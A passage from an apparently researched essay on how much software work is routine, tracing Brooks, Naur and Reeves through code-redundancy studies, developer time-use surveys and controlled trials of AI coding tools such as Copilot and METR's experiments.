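Libraries also leave some repetition behind, because each program still needs code to set them up and connect them. Tools were generating much of that code long before coding agents existed. Bennett notes that twenty years ago Rails, a framework for building websites, could already produce the skeleton of an application and the code for creating, finding, changing and deleting records. Agents make it even less worthwhile to merge similar code, since writing it again takes almost no effort. McKinney reports in *The Mythical Agent Month* that they also add boilerplate to guard against errors that rarely occur. A program can therefore contain more boilerplate without requiring more work from people.

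### Knowledge that the code leaves out

Brooks thought the hard part was the design, while Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, thought it was the programmers' understanding, which no document could fully record. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program know which part of the real world each piece of code corresponds to, why the piece is written as it is, and how a new requirement would best fit in. Naur considered this theory the main product of programming, and the code and documentation secondary.

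In Naur's first example, one group of programmers had built a compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the full code with notes, a good deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases it still proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, and ignored facilities that the documentation described at length. The original programmers spotted these mistakes immediately and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but later additions had made it useless.

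Naur concluded from cases like this that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He thought that rebuilding the theory from documents alone was "strictly impossible", and that a new team should usually discard the old code and start again. He also rejected the comparison of programming with industrial production, in which programmers are replaceable components who follow rules. The factory at System Development Corporation depended on programmers being able to work from other people's specifications.

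Naur's evidence is a few cases that he knew at first hand or heard about from the people involved. He criticised programming methods for lacking controlled experiments, but he had none for his own view. Toshiba's library is a partial counterexample, because its programmers successfully reused parts that others had written. But reuse clearly saved them time only when about 80% of a part could stay unchanged. This fits Naur's account, because people need a program's theory to change it but not to run it.

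A coding agent that takes on an old system is in much the same position as the second group, except that the original programmers may no longer be around to advise it. According to *Code Digital Twin* (2025), the reasons behind a system's structure often exist only in developers' experience and informal notes, and language models cannot reliably reconstruct them. Ewerlöf concludes that people cannot hand their understanding of software to AI, and that they need this understanding to take ownership of the software. In *Agentic Software* (2026), Cao cites a test in which twelve leading models scored above 80% on isolated tasks but at most 38% when agents had to make a long series of changes to the same software, because early errors affected all later work. Cao attributes the gap to the agents' memory and checking methods and expects it to close, whereas Naur would have expected some of it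 to remain.

### Code as the design

Reeves asked what engineers hand to a factory. In other industries, a design team gives its documents to a manufacturing team, which can then build any number of copies without further help. Reeves could find only one software document complete enough for that, the source code, so he regarded the compiler as the factory.

This explains some habits that make software look undisciplined next to other engineering. Bridge designers calculate and test scale models because a failed bridge is expensive. Programmers can build the real thing for almost nothing, so they build it, run it and correct it. It also explains why design documents are more accurate when programmers write them after the code, which has by then been corrected.

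Reeves admitted that he might not be able to prove his premise, and defended it mainly by pointing to how much it explained. Thirteen years later, in an essay on the website developer.*, he complained that his critics argued in a circle, assuming that coding is a kind of manufacturing and then concluding that it cannot be design. The complaint is fair, although Reeves had started from an assumption too. He also disagreed with Naur about what documents can do. Reeves accepted that designers learn things about the customer's world that never reach the code, and wanted them to write these down, whereas Naur thought the most important part could not be written down.

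Reeves's test is useful for judging a factory of coding agents. If agents can build the right program from a specification without making further choices that matter, the specification is the design, and the agents and the compiler do the manufacturing. But if the clinic's specification requires moving "the least urgent appointment" and the agents have to decide whether a vaccination is less urgent than a blood test, they are designing.

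### If copying is free, why have a factory?

The argument from free copying is still made. *We never needed software factories* (Separate Concerns, 2026) defines a factory as a place for mass-producing identical items, and points out that copying software costs almost nothing, even with some personalisation. An automated system that fixes reported bugs changes one shared product, so the essay classes it as maintenance. On this view, coding agents improve a workshop's tools, much as replacing chisels with computer-controlled cutting machines does.

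This is a good objection to comparing software with a plant that stamps out car doors, but few software factories have worked that way. Bemer's definition did not mention identical products, and Toshiba's factory saved work on power-station programs that differed from plant to plant. Naur himself described a system for monitoring industrial production, about 200,000 lines long, which its maker adapted to the sensors and displays at each customer's site. Each adaptation takes new work, which a standard process might make cheaper. James Coggins, whom Brooks quoted in 1995, expected similar savings from object-oriented programming, which builds software from self-contained parts. He wrote that it would not speed up the first project or the next one, but that "the fifth one in that family will go blazingly fast."

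Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "factory". *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates* (Osmani, 2026) uses it for an automated process that still has an owner, which is compatible with Separate Concerns' workshop. The remaining disagreement is whether enough projects are alike to repay the cost of setting up the process. The fact that software can be copied for free does not settle this, because a company can copy only what it already has.

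### Brooks on artificial intelligence

Many people in 1986 expected artificial intelligence to provide the tenfold gain, but Brooks did not. He thought techniques for one problem, such as recognising speech, had little in common with those for another, such as recognising images, and he could not see how either would help programmers. He argued that even a perfect way of dictating programs would bring only a marginal gain, because the hard thing is "deciding what to say, not saying it."

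Brooks was more hopeful about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human experts. They could suggest tests or likely causes of a fault, and give beginners the benefit of the best programmers' experience, which he called "no small contribution". The difficulty was finding experts who could explain why they did things. He was sceptical about automatic programming, which generates a program from a statement of the problem. It already worked for sorting data and solving some differential equations, where a few numbers describe the problem, many methods are known and clear rules exist for choosing among them. He found it hard even to imagine how anyone could extend it to ordinary software.

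Language models did extend it, as Lee points out in *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding*. Lee adds that coding assistants also help indirectly with the essential part. A developer types a request, runs the result, sees that it does the wrong thing and realises what the request should have specified. Brooks had recommended much the same process. He thought clients could not completely specify a modern program until they had tried some versions of it, and rapid prototyping was one of his four proposals for attacking the essential difficulty. If agents produce prototypes in minutes, they can reduce the unique hours that the ceiling formula holds fixed.

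### The forecast in 1995 and in 2026

By 1995 nobody had shown Brooks a single tool that made programmers ten times as productive. Yourdon reported fivefold gains from workstations and software tools, and DeMarco had seen no organisation achieve a tenfold gain even from all the new techniques together. Brooks conceded that his hope of such a combined gain had probably been too optimistic. His strongest critic, the computer scientist David Harel, argued that the same paper would have been badly wrong in 1952. Brooks replied that accidental difficulties had dominated in the 1950s, so his argument would not have applied then. The reply is sound, but it means that anyone using the forecast must first estimate how much of the difficulty is still accidental.

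Many writers in 2026 still accept the argument. Bennett holds that anyone who accepts it must also believe that language models cannot bring a tenfold gain, and says he spends most of his own time talking to people, specifying, testing and reviewing. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) and *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) both conclude that AI reduces accidental complexity while essential complexity remains. That conclusion risks becoming true by definition, because if people call a difficulty accidental as soon as a machine removes it, no machine can ever reduce the essential part. Brooks's claim is testable only if someone decides beforehand which difficulties are essential.

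Cao, who holds that software has no manufacturing step, takes the opposite side, arguing that software's complexity outgrows the fixed capacity of human minds while the capacity of models keeps growing, so agents can go on to problems that people could not afford to solve. Cao therefore rejects Brooks's assumption that the essential work must proceed at human speed. A commentary in Fortune (2026) claims that AI has overcome a different rule, Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late project makes it later. A small team with enough computing power may no longer need to add people, but that would not disprove the ceiling.

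McKinney, who basically no longer writes code by hand, considers accidental complexity solved and finds that Brooks predicted the problems that remain. Agents have trouble with design problems that have no precedent, and they cannot reliably tell necessary complexity from the unnecessary complexity they add. In two of McKinney's projects, they began to struggle with their own bloated code as it approached 100,000 lines. Still, he thinks that the typical software consulting company is "completely toast" and that expert designers will remain necessary for perhaps the hardest 1% of the work. He also acknowledges that he may be trying to justify his own continued relevance.

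## 2010 to 2026: measuring how much of the work is repeated

Brooks said in 1995 that measurement could in principle settle how much of programming was accidental work. Nobody has measured exactly that, but by 2010 researchers had enough public code to measure a related quantity, the share of a program's text that already exists elsewhere. Others have surveyed developers or monitored their computers to find out how they spend their time. The studies of code contain figures as far apart as 98% repeated and 87% unique, and both are right because they count different things.

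### Pasting a program together

*A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code* (Gabel and Su, 2010) begins with a thought experiment. A programmer starting a new project can search all the code ever written, but has a broken keyboard that can only copy and paste. The more of the project the programmer can finish this way, the less unique it is.

Gabel and Su used about 6,000 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java, totaling 420 million lines, as a stand-in for all code. Most of the lines came from one release of Fedora, a version of Linux that comes with thousands of programs. They treated each project as a string of tokens, the smallest units of code, such as a name, a number or a bracket. A typical line has about six tokens. They chose a fragment length, then searched the other projects for every run of that many consecutive tokens. A token counts as redundant if at least one of the runs containing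 it appears in another project, and a project's redundancy is its share of such tokens.

The paper's example is the 11-token line `if ((path[dlen] == '/'))`, which checks for a slash in a file's location. If another program contains `while (path[dlen] == '/')`, the two lines share eight consecutive tokens. So 8 of the 11 tokens are redundant when the fragment length is eight, and none are when it is nine.

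Two programs may have identical code except for the names they use, such as "patient" in one and "customer" in the other. Gabel and Su therefore searched once for the exact text and once after replacing names with neutral labels. The table gives the redundancy of the median project.

| Fragment length | Approximate lines | C, exact text | C, names replaced | Java, exact text | Java, names replaced |
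|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 1 | 63.3% | 98.3% | 69.5% | 98.2% |
| 20 tokens | 3 | 7.8% | 59.5% | 9.6% | 72.2% |
| 35 tokens | 5 | 4.1% | 14.8% | 3.9% | 23.0% |
| 77 tokens | 11–12 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 120 tokens | 17–18 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 2.6% |

Apart from the names, almost any single line of code already exists in some other program. But in passages of a dozen lines, about 95% of a typical project is new. When a search compares 20 tokens at a time, or about three lines, it finds 59.5% of C code in other programs, with names still ignored. That share rises to 98.5% if up to four of the 20 tokens can differ. But four tokens can hold most of the meaning of three lines. Replacing "earlier than" with "later than" in the clinic's rule for urgent cases changes one token and reverses the rule.

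Copying of whole files explains little of this redundancy, because Gabel and Su ignored matches from identical files and from files with the same name. They also skipped the lines at the top of a file that load libraries. A larger collection would probably have given similar results. When they measured one strategy game against growing samples of the collection, the game's redundancy almost stopped rising before the sample included half of the files. They studied only open-source code and none of the languages made for websites, though they doubted commercial code would look very different.

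A few projects were exceptions. A program that stitches photographs into panoramas had exceptionally low redundancy even in short fragments, which Gabel and Su tentatively attributed to its specialised subject. A text editor had far more redundancy than usual because tools had generated over half of its code.

Gabel and Su suggested that programming tools might one day complete whole statements, blocks or functions, as coding assistants now do. Their result is weaker support for the idea of a factory that assembles programs from stock parts, because a programmer who can find nearly every line in existing code still has to know which line should come next.

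### Repetition in a project's own history

Much professional programming consists of changing existing code. In *The Uniqueness of Changes*, Ray, Nagappan and colleagues (2015) therefore examined more than 17 million lines that about 6,000 developers had added or deleted in two Microsoft projects and in Linux over at least two years. They counted an edit as repeated if the same project's history contained another edit of the same kind, with the same structure, inside a matching stretch of at least 50 tokens, or seven to eight lines. The stretch could include unchanged code around the edit.

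By this count, 75% of the changed lines were unique in one Microsoft project, 83% in the other and 87% in Linux. The share was higher when a match had to be longer. In Linux, it was 71% when a match needed 10 tokens and 94% when it needed 100.

About two-thirds of repeated changes matched another edit to the same file, often one that the developer had submitted at the same time. A typical pattern was used three or four times within about two months and then dropped out of use. In the Microsoft projects, 86% of the patterns each belonged to a single developer. Repetition also varied widely within Linux. In one folder of sound drivers, which let Linux operate particular sound hardware, 94% of changes were repeats, while in a module that keeps a journal for the file system, 97.5% were unique. Drivers for related devices need similar edits. In February 2013 one developer changed how a driver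 for a wireless chip handled bandwidth, and in May another made nearly the same change to the driver for a related chip.

Ray and colleagues also built a tool that suggested edits from the project's past. Between 52% and 60% of its suggestions matched what developers later wrote, but its accuracy rose and fell as patterns came into use and disappeared.

The study estimated risk by counting the bug fixes each file received in the months after a change. In the Microsoft projects, changes made up mostly of repeated lines were followed by about half as many fixes as other changes. In Linux the ratio was between 0.85 and 1.02, so repetition made almost no difference. The method is rough, since a later fix to a file may be unrelated to the earlier change. Still, the Microsoft result suggests that unique lines there needed more care than repeated ones.

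### Why the two results agree

Most of the gap between 98% repeated and 87% unique comes from the length of the fragments. In Linux, which is written in C, 12.6% of changed lines were repeats at 50 tokens. Gabel and Su didn't report a figure for 50 tokens across all their projects, but the repeated share in their C projects fell from 14.8% at 35 tokens to 4.5% at 77. The two studies' results are therefore similar at similar lengths.

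Gabel and Su compared each project with thousands of others, while Ray and colleagues compared each change only with the recent history of its own project. Ray and colleagues would have counted a sorting procedure that was new to Linux as unique, even if ten thousand other programs contained it. The share of Linux work without precedent must therefore be smaller than their 87%. But a project's own history is a good place to look for long matches, because the same people work there under the same conventions. At 100 tokens, 6.4% of Linux changes repeated something, more than the 4.5% that Gabel and Su found in C at 77 tokens.

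The share of repeated code in a project depends on when someone measures it. Gabel and Su measured code as it stands, including any boilerplate from a project's first weeks, while Ray and colleagues measured changes to large projects that had acquired their boilerplate years before. The clinic's new booking system would resemble Gabel and Su's material while developers are building it and Ray's material once they are maintaining it.

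A third study, *A Large-Scale Study on Repetitiveness, Containment, and Composability of Routines* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2016), examined 17.5 million functions, or self-contained blocks of code, from 9,224 Java projects. Instead of comparing text, it represented each function as a graph of how its steps depend on one another, which ignores some differences in wording. Within a project, 12.1% of functions repeated, and only 3.3% had an exact match in another project. But 14.3% consisted entirely of smaller pieces that existed elsewhere. As in Gabel and Su's results, small pieces of code repeated more often than larger ones.

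None of these methods can detect that a login page in Java and one in Python do the same job, so their counts of long matches are a lower limit on how much of the work repeats earlier work.

### Copied files and compulsory punctuation

In *DéjàVu* (2017), Lopes, Maj and colleagues counted the copied files that Gabel and Su had excluded. They analysed 428 million files from 4.5 million projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They left out forks, which are whole-project copies that GitHub labels as such. Only 85 million of the files were distinct, so about 80% duplicated another file.

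The share of files that were distinct varied widely by language. It was 60% in Java, 29% in Python, 27% in C++ and 6% in JavaScript, according to *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (Máj, 2023), a thesis by a member of the same team. Many JavaScript developers had stored the libraries they used alongside their own code. *DéjàVu* reports that only 6% of projects did this, but the libraries accounted for almost 70% of the JavaScript files. Copied libraries also explained most exact duplicates in the other languages, and most near-duplicates came from tools that generate code.

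Nobody spent working hours writing those copies. Because copying is free, as Spolsky described, a program can consist mostly of repeated files while its developers do little repeated work. Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019), in *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, studied an archive covering 50 million projects and found that the number of source files never seen before had grown exponentially for more than 40 years. Gabel and Su had raised the idea of a "singularity" at which programmers would have written all the software anyone needs, and called it somewhat absurd. There is no sign of one in the archive, although changing a single line can be enough to make a file new.

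Another dispute is over how much of the repetition in hand-written code comes only from the syntax that the programming language requires. Every statement in C has to end in a semicolon or a bracket, so a tool can predict the semicolon without learning anything about the program. Researchers study this with language models, which estimate the probability of each possible next token. They measure the model's average surprise, where a token given a probability of 1/2 counts as 1 bit and one given a probability of 1/8 counts as 3 bits. In 2012 Hindle and colleagues showed that simple language models predicted code better than they predicted English.

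In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu tested whether grammar explained why code is more repetitive than English. In one test they removed keywords, operators and punctuation from Java, and the corresponding small words from English. In another they gave the models the grammatical structure of both. Java remained significantly more repetitive. They also found that legal and technical texts, and English by people who had learned it as a second language, are repetitive in much the same way as code. People may prefer familiar wording when writing is hard or a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, though Casalnuovo and colleagues accept that this evidence doesn't prove it.

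Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Is Code Really More 'Natural' Than English?*, studied 134 projects in seven languages and attributed more of the repetition in code to syntax. With syntax removed, Java was only about 10–20% more repetitive than the technical English on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. But calls to ready-made libraries remained highly predictable. For example, the code for opening and reading a file looks almost the same in thousands of projects.

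Both teams found repetition that grammar doesn't explain, but they disagree about how much there is. In the clinic's system, most of it would be in places like the code that connects to the phone company's service. Tests can also make code look more predictable than it is. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication* (2018) points out that a model scores too well if the same file appears in both its training material and the test.

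### Where the hours go

If tools could produce all the repeated code instantly, the time saved would depend on how long developers spend writing code, which researchers have measured in several ways.

Meyer, Barr and colleagues, in *Today was a Good Day*, collected 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers, who described their workday and estimated the time each activity took. Thomas Zimmermann, one of the researchers, said on a Microsoft Research (2019) podcast that developers spent about half the day on development of any kind and the rest on meetings, email and similar work. He said they wrote code for 96 minutes on a good day and 66 on a bad one.

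In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) logged the mouse and keyboard activity of 78 developers over two weeks, on seven projects at two Chinese outsourcing companies. The developers spent 57.6% of the 3,148 logged hours understanding programs, for instance by reading code, documentation or web pages. They spent another 24.0% navigating and only 5.0% editing code. The log left out meetings and idle time, so it covered about 40 hours per person. On average, each developer edited code for roughly two hours in ten working days.

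These figures support the plausibility of Naur's idea that programmers mainly build up an understanding, but they don't show that the understanding was hard to replace. Xia and colleagues examined 200 sessions in which a developer spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand something. Missing or inadequate comments played a part in 46% of the sessions, and meaningless names in 38%. One developer spent half an hour searching more than 2,000 lines of stock-trading code for a fault. Another needed over two hours to understand a requirement about transferring funds because the description was too short and unclear. A tool that summarises code could shorten the search for the fault. The unclear requirement is closer to unique work, since somebody has to find out what the customer wants.

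*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States in June and July 2024, asking how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the past week. Coding took about 11% of their time, slightly less than meetings and other communication at about 12%. Debugging took 9%, designing 6% and reviewing other people's changes 5%. The developers said that coding would take 20% of an ideal week and design 15%. Only 8% of the people invited completed the survey, which ran during a security campaign at Microsoft.

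The newest estimate is much higher. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) asked developers at the German software company SAP how they spend their usual week. The 21 who answered reported spending 29.0% of it writing code, 17.5% in meetings, 13.9% debugging and 10.3% running tests.

The last column of the table applies the ceiling formula to these results. The Microsoft figures are minutes as a share of an eight-hour day, and the figures from Xia and colleagues are shares of active time at the computer.

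| Study | Evidence | Share of time writing code | Whole job, if writing took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 5,971 self-reports | 14–20% | 1.2 to 1.25 times faster |
| Xia and colleagues | 78 developers' logged activity | 5% | 1.05 times faster |
| Kumar and colleagues | survey of 484 developers | about 11% | 1.12 times faster |
| Brandebusemeyer and colleagues | estimates by 21 developers | 29% | 1.4 times faster |

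Much of the spread comes from how each study defines coding. Xia and colleagues counted time as editing only while the developer was changing code, so a pause to think between two lines fell into another category. Kumar and colleagues asked about coding new features and listed debugging, testing and reorganising old code separately. Microsoft estimates that developers across the industry spend roughly 15% of the day writing new code, or 25–30% with testing and debugging included. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a survey in which coding, defined more broadly still, took more than 60%. The method matters too, because people who estimate their own week may remember the coding better than the interruptions.

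Some popular figures also have little evidence behind them. *Evolving with AI* (2026) repeats an estimate that developers spend 70% of their time in the programming editor understanding code. The estimate appears to come from a study of 18 people. Xia and colleagues note that only seven of them were professionals.

AI tools are changing how developers divide their time. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 80% of engineers in a first survey and 82% in a second said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only activity that tended to take longer, and the increase was modest. Screen recordings from a trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) also show developers spending less time coding and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing.

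### Lines, hours and value

The time-use studies divide the day by activity, but the factory claim is about the share of work that is routine, and any activity can include both routine and unique work. In the clinic's project, writing and testing the code that saves a patient's address are routine. A meeting can be a routine progress update, or a nurse can use it to explain which complaints can't wait. None of these studies recorded, for each hour, whether somebody had done the same task before. So the 11% that Kumar and colleagues found can't be read as the share of routine work, or the other 89% as the share of unique work.

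Counting lines does not show how much of the work is repeated either, because copied code inflates the count, as it did at Toshiba, and a single changed line can follow half an hour of reading. The number of changes is also a poor measure of time. In the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21 to 43 after AI tools arrived, while days with recorded activity rose only from 14 to 15.

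Suppose the clinic's finished system has 40,000 lines and the project took 1,000 hours. The rule for moving appointments takes up 200 lines, many of which would count as redundant in Gabel and Su's study. Working out the rule took 50 hours, mostly in conversation with doctors and receptionists. The rule is 0.5% of the lines but 5% of the hours. These figures are also invented, but they show how a short piece of ordinary-looking code can take ten times as much effort as its length suggests.

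The rule's share of the value is harder to define. The receptionists may go back to paper if the rule is wrong, but the system is equally useless if nobody can log in. Judged by what the clinic would lose without each part, the rule and the login page are each worth the whole system, so their shares add up to more than 100%. Value can also be defined as what each part adds to the products the clinic could have bought instead. The login page then adds nothing, because every rival product has one, and the rule adds whatever made the clinic pay for its own system. People who say the unique part decides whether software is worth having usually need this second meaning, which makes their claim close to true by definition.

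However, unique code is not necessarily valuable. A misspelled error message, for example, may appear in no other program. The sound drivers in Linux consist largely of repeated changes, but people need them for their sound cards to work.

The share of hours also depends on how much effort the work takes. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of how engineers use coding agents, respondents said they often gave agents tasks they would otherwise have put off, or work in unfamiliar code. Only one of 44 said the work would have happened anyway, just more slowly. If the clinic's developers use agents to add reports that nobody would have paid for before, routine code will make up more of the system, although the clinic's most valuable rule has not changed. The extra output can also take up other people's time. Of the 299 people who answered a question about it, 55% had handled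 material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week.

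## 2022 to 2026: experiments with AI coding tools

If AI tools are best at routine work, they should save the most time on tasks that closely repeat earlier ones. Researchers have run controlled trials of these tools since 2022, but none of the main trials compared routine tasks with unique ones. Testing this means comparing results across trials, which also differ in the tools used, how well the developers knew the code and what the researchers counted as output.

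### A web server from scratch

In May and June 2022, shortly before GitHub put Copilot on general sale, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They gave Copilot, which suggested lines and whole functions as a programmer typed, to 45 of them chosen at random. All 95 were asked to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Two of the four researchers worked for GitHub and a third for Microsoft, GitHub's owner.

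The program had to read a request for a file and return either the file or the right error code. It did not have to handle real network traffic. Participants started from a skeleton and finished when their program passed twelve automatic tests, which they could see. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 21% to 89%.

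Few programming tasks are more routine than this one, which the job advertisement called "a routine engineering task". Many programmers had written such servers before, the instructions described the result completely, and the tests checked it. If the same saving applied to all 800 routine hours of the clinic's booking system, they would take about 354 hours. The whole project would take 554 hours instead of 1,000, which is 1.8 times as fast. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the clinic's routine parts also have to fit into a larger system, while the web server stood alone.

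*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that this one short exercise produced the most-repeated productivity figure in the literature reviewed. Harder exercises gave smaller savings. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a complex task typical of large companies and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) cites a study of code for creating, reading, changing and deleting records, in which Copilot reduced effort by about 70% on simple tasks and 20% on more complex ones. This pattern fits the view of routine software work as factory production, although a complex task can still repeat earlier work.

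### Ordinary work at three companies

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran field trials of Copilot to decide whether to adopt it. The trials began between September 2022 and the autumn of 2023. Each company gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest, while all of them carried on with their normal work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results for 4,867 developers.

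Using Copilot increased the number of pull requests developers completed each week by an estimated 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Many developers didn't take up the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. The 26% therefore applies to developers who used Copilot because they were invited, not to everyone invited. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. Including that trial's very noisy results lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

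Less experienced developers adopted Copilot more often and gained more from it. This makes sense if the tool mainly supplies familiar patterns, because a pattern that is routine for the company can be new to a recent hire.

Cui and colleagues could not tell how routine the work was, since a pull request might contain a copied form or a new pricing rule. They argue that the typical pull request stays fairly stable in size within a company. But a developer who splits the same work into smaller pieces completes more pull requests without getting more done. Evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of changes, while at Accenture a smaller share of attempts to build the software succeeded.

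### Experts in large projects they knew well

METR, which tests what AI systems can do, tried to avoid both artificial exercises and counting units of work that can vary in size. It published the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

Sixteen developers listed real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They kept each task to about two hours or less and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. AI was then randomly allowed on 136 tasks and forbidden on 110. Because the developers had defined each task before the assignment, they could not appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting up the work. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7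 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

METR defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative S would mean that AI saved time. The estimate of S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so the developers were slower when they could use AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' forecasts, and METR corrected for that.

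One task was to fix a tool for splitting text into sentences, which counted "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as three sentences. Earlier projects are unlikely to contain a fix for that fault, but anyone can check whether a fix works. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were ten years old on average, so most of the work probably resembled the Linux changes that Ray and colleagues studied, few of which repeated earlier ones. However, METR did not grade the tasks by how much they repeated earlier work.

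For the later tasks, it did ask the developers how often they had done that type of work before. AI slowed them down more on types of task they knew well and on tasks they could do from memory. A simple version of the factory claim would instead predict that AI helps most on tasks people have done many times.

METR considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- **Over-optimism.** The developers believed AI was helping, so they went on using it when it wasn't.
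- **Familiarity.** They already worked fast on code they had known for years. One said an agent could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part.
- **Size and complexity.** They reported that the tools did worse in large projects, sometimes editing unrelated parts of the code.
- **Unreliable output.** They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line, and 56% often had to make major changes.
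- **Unwritten knowledge.** The tools did not know things that the developers had never recorded, such as why one odd line had to stay so that older data would still work.

The last of these is close to Naur's view that a program's theory exists only in its programmers' heads. METR warned that the trial was too small to establish any single cause, and the developers' other comments suggest that the result would not apply to unfamiliar work. One developer, who was using Git hooks for the first time, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Git hooks are small scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change. They are thoroughly documented, so the task was routine in general, though new to this developer.

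### Feeling faster

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%, about 40 percentage points away from the measured result. Outsiders' forecasts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%.

People can also underestimate the tools. Peng's participants thought Copilot gave them a 35% gain, but the measured gain was 56%. Programmers who had worked without Copilot and had only watched a one-minute video about it also guessed 35%. In both trials, using the tool hardly changed what people believed about it, so their estimates may reflect their expectations more than the work. Ease may also have influenced the estimates, since some of METR's developers found that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

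In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said they did tasks three times faster with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, even though the chart matters little to the project.

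Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

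The same problem affects estimates that do not rely on developers' own opinions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used three AI models to estimate how long one experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By these estimates, a single day's output would have taken more than 24 hours to reproduce without AI in a small but growing share of cases. The estimates measure the labour needed to reproduce the changes, whether or not anybody would have paid for it.

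### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second round in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, and both intervals include zero.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The trial was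 therefore losing the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and could no longer say how long a task had taken them.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a time saving of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So developers apparently have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much it helps. If that is right, including the tasks they held back would have raised the estimate.

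METR responded by comparing two AI models with each other instead of comparing AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published at the end of November, gave every participant eight working hours to speed up the same program, which further trains an AI model on new data. Participants were randomly assigned to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task is routine in the sense that the result is easy to check by timing the program. By the standard of precedent it is perhaps only partly routine, because the instructions cannot specify in advance which changes will work.

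### After the code goes in

A trial that stops when a task is finished doesn't measure how the new code affects later work. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) followed 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They identified adoption by a settings file stored with the code, and compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file. The method assumes that the two groups would have developed similarly if nobody had adopted Cursor.

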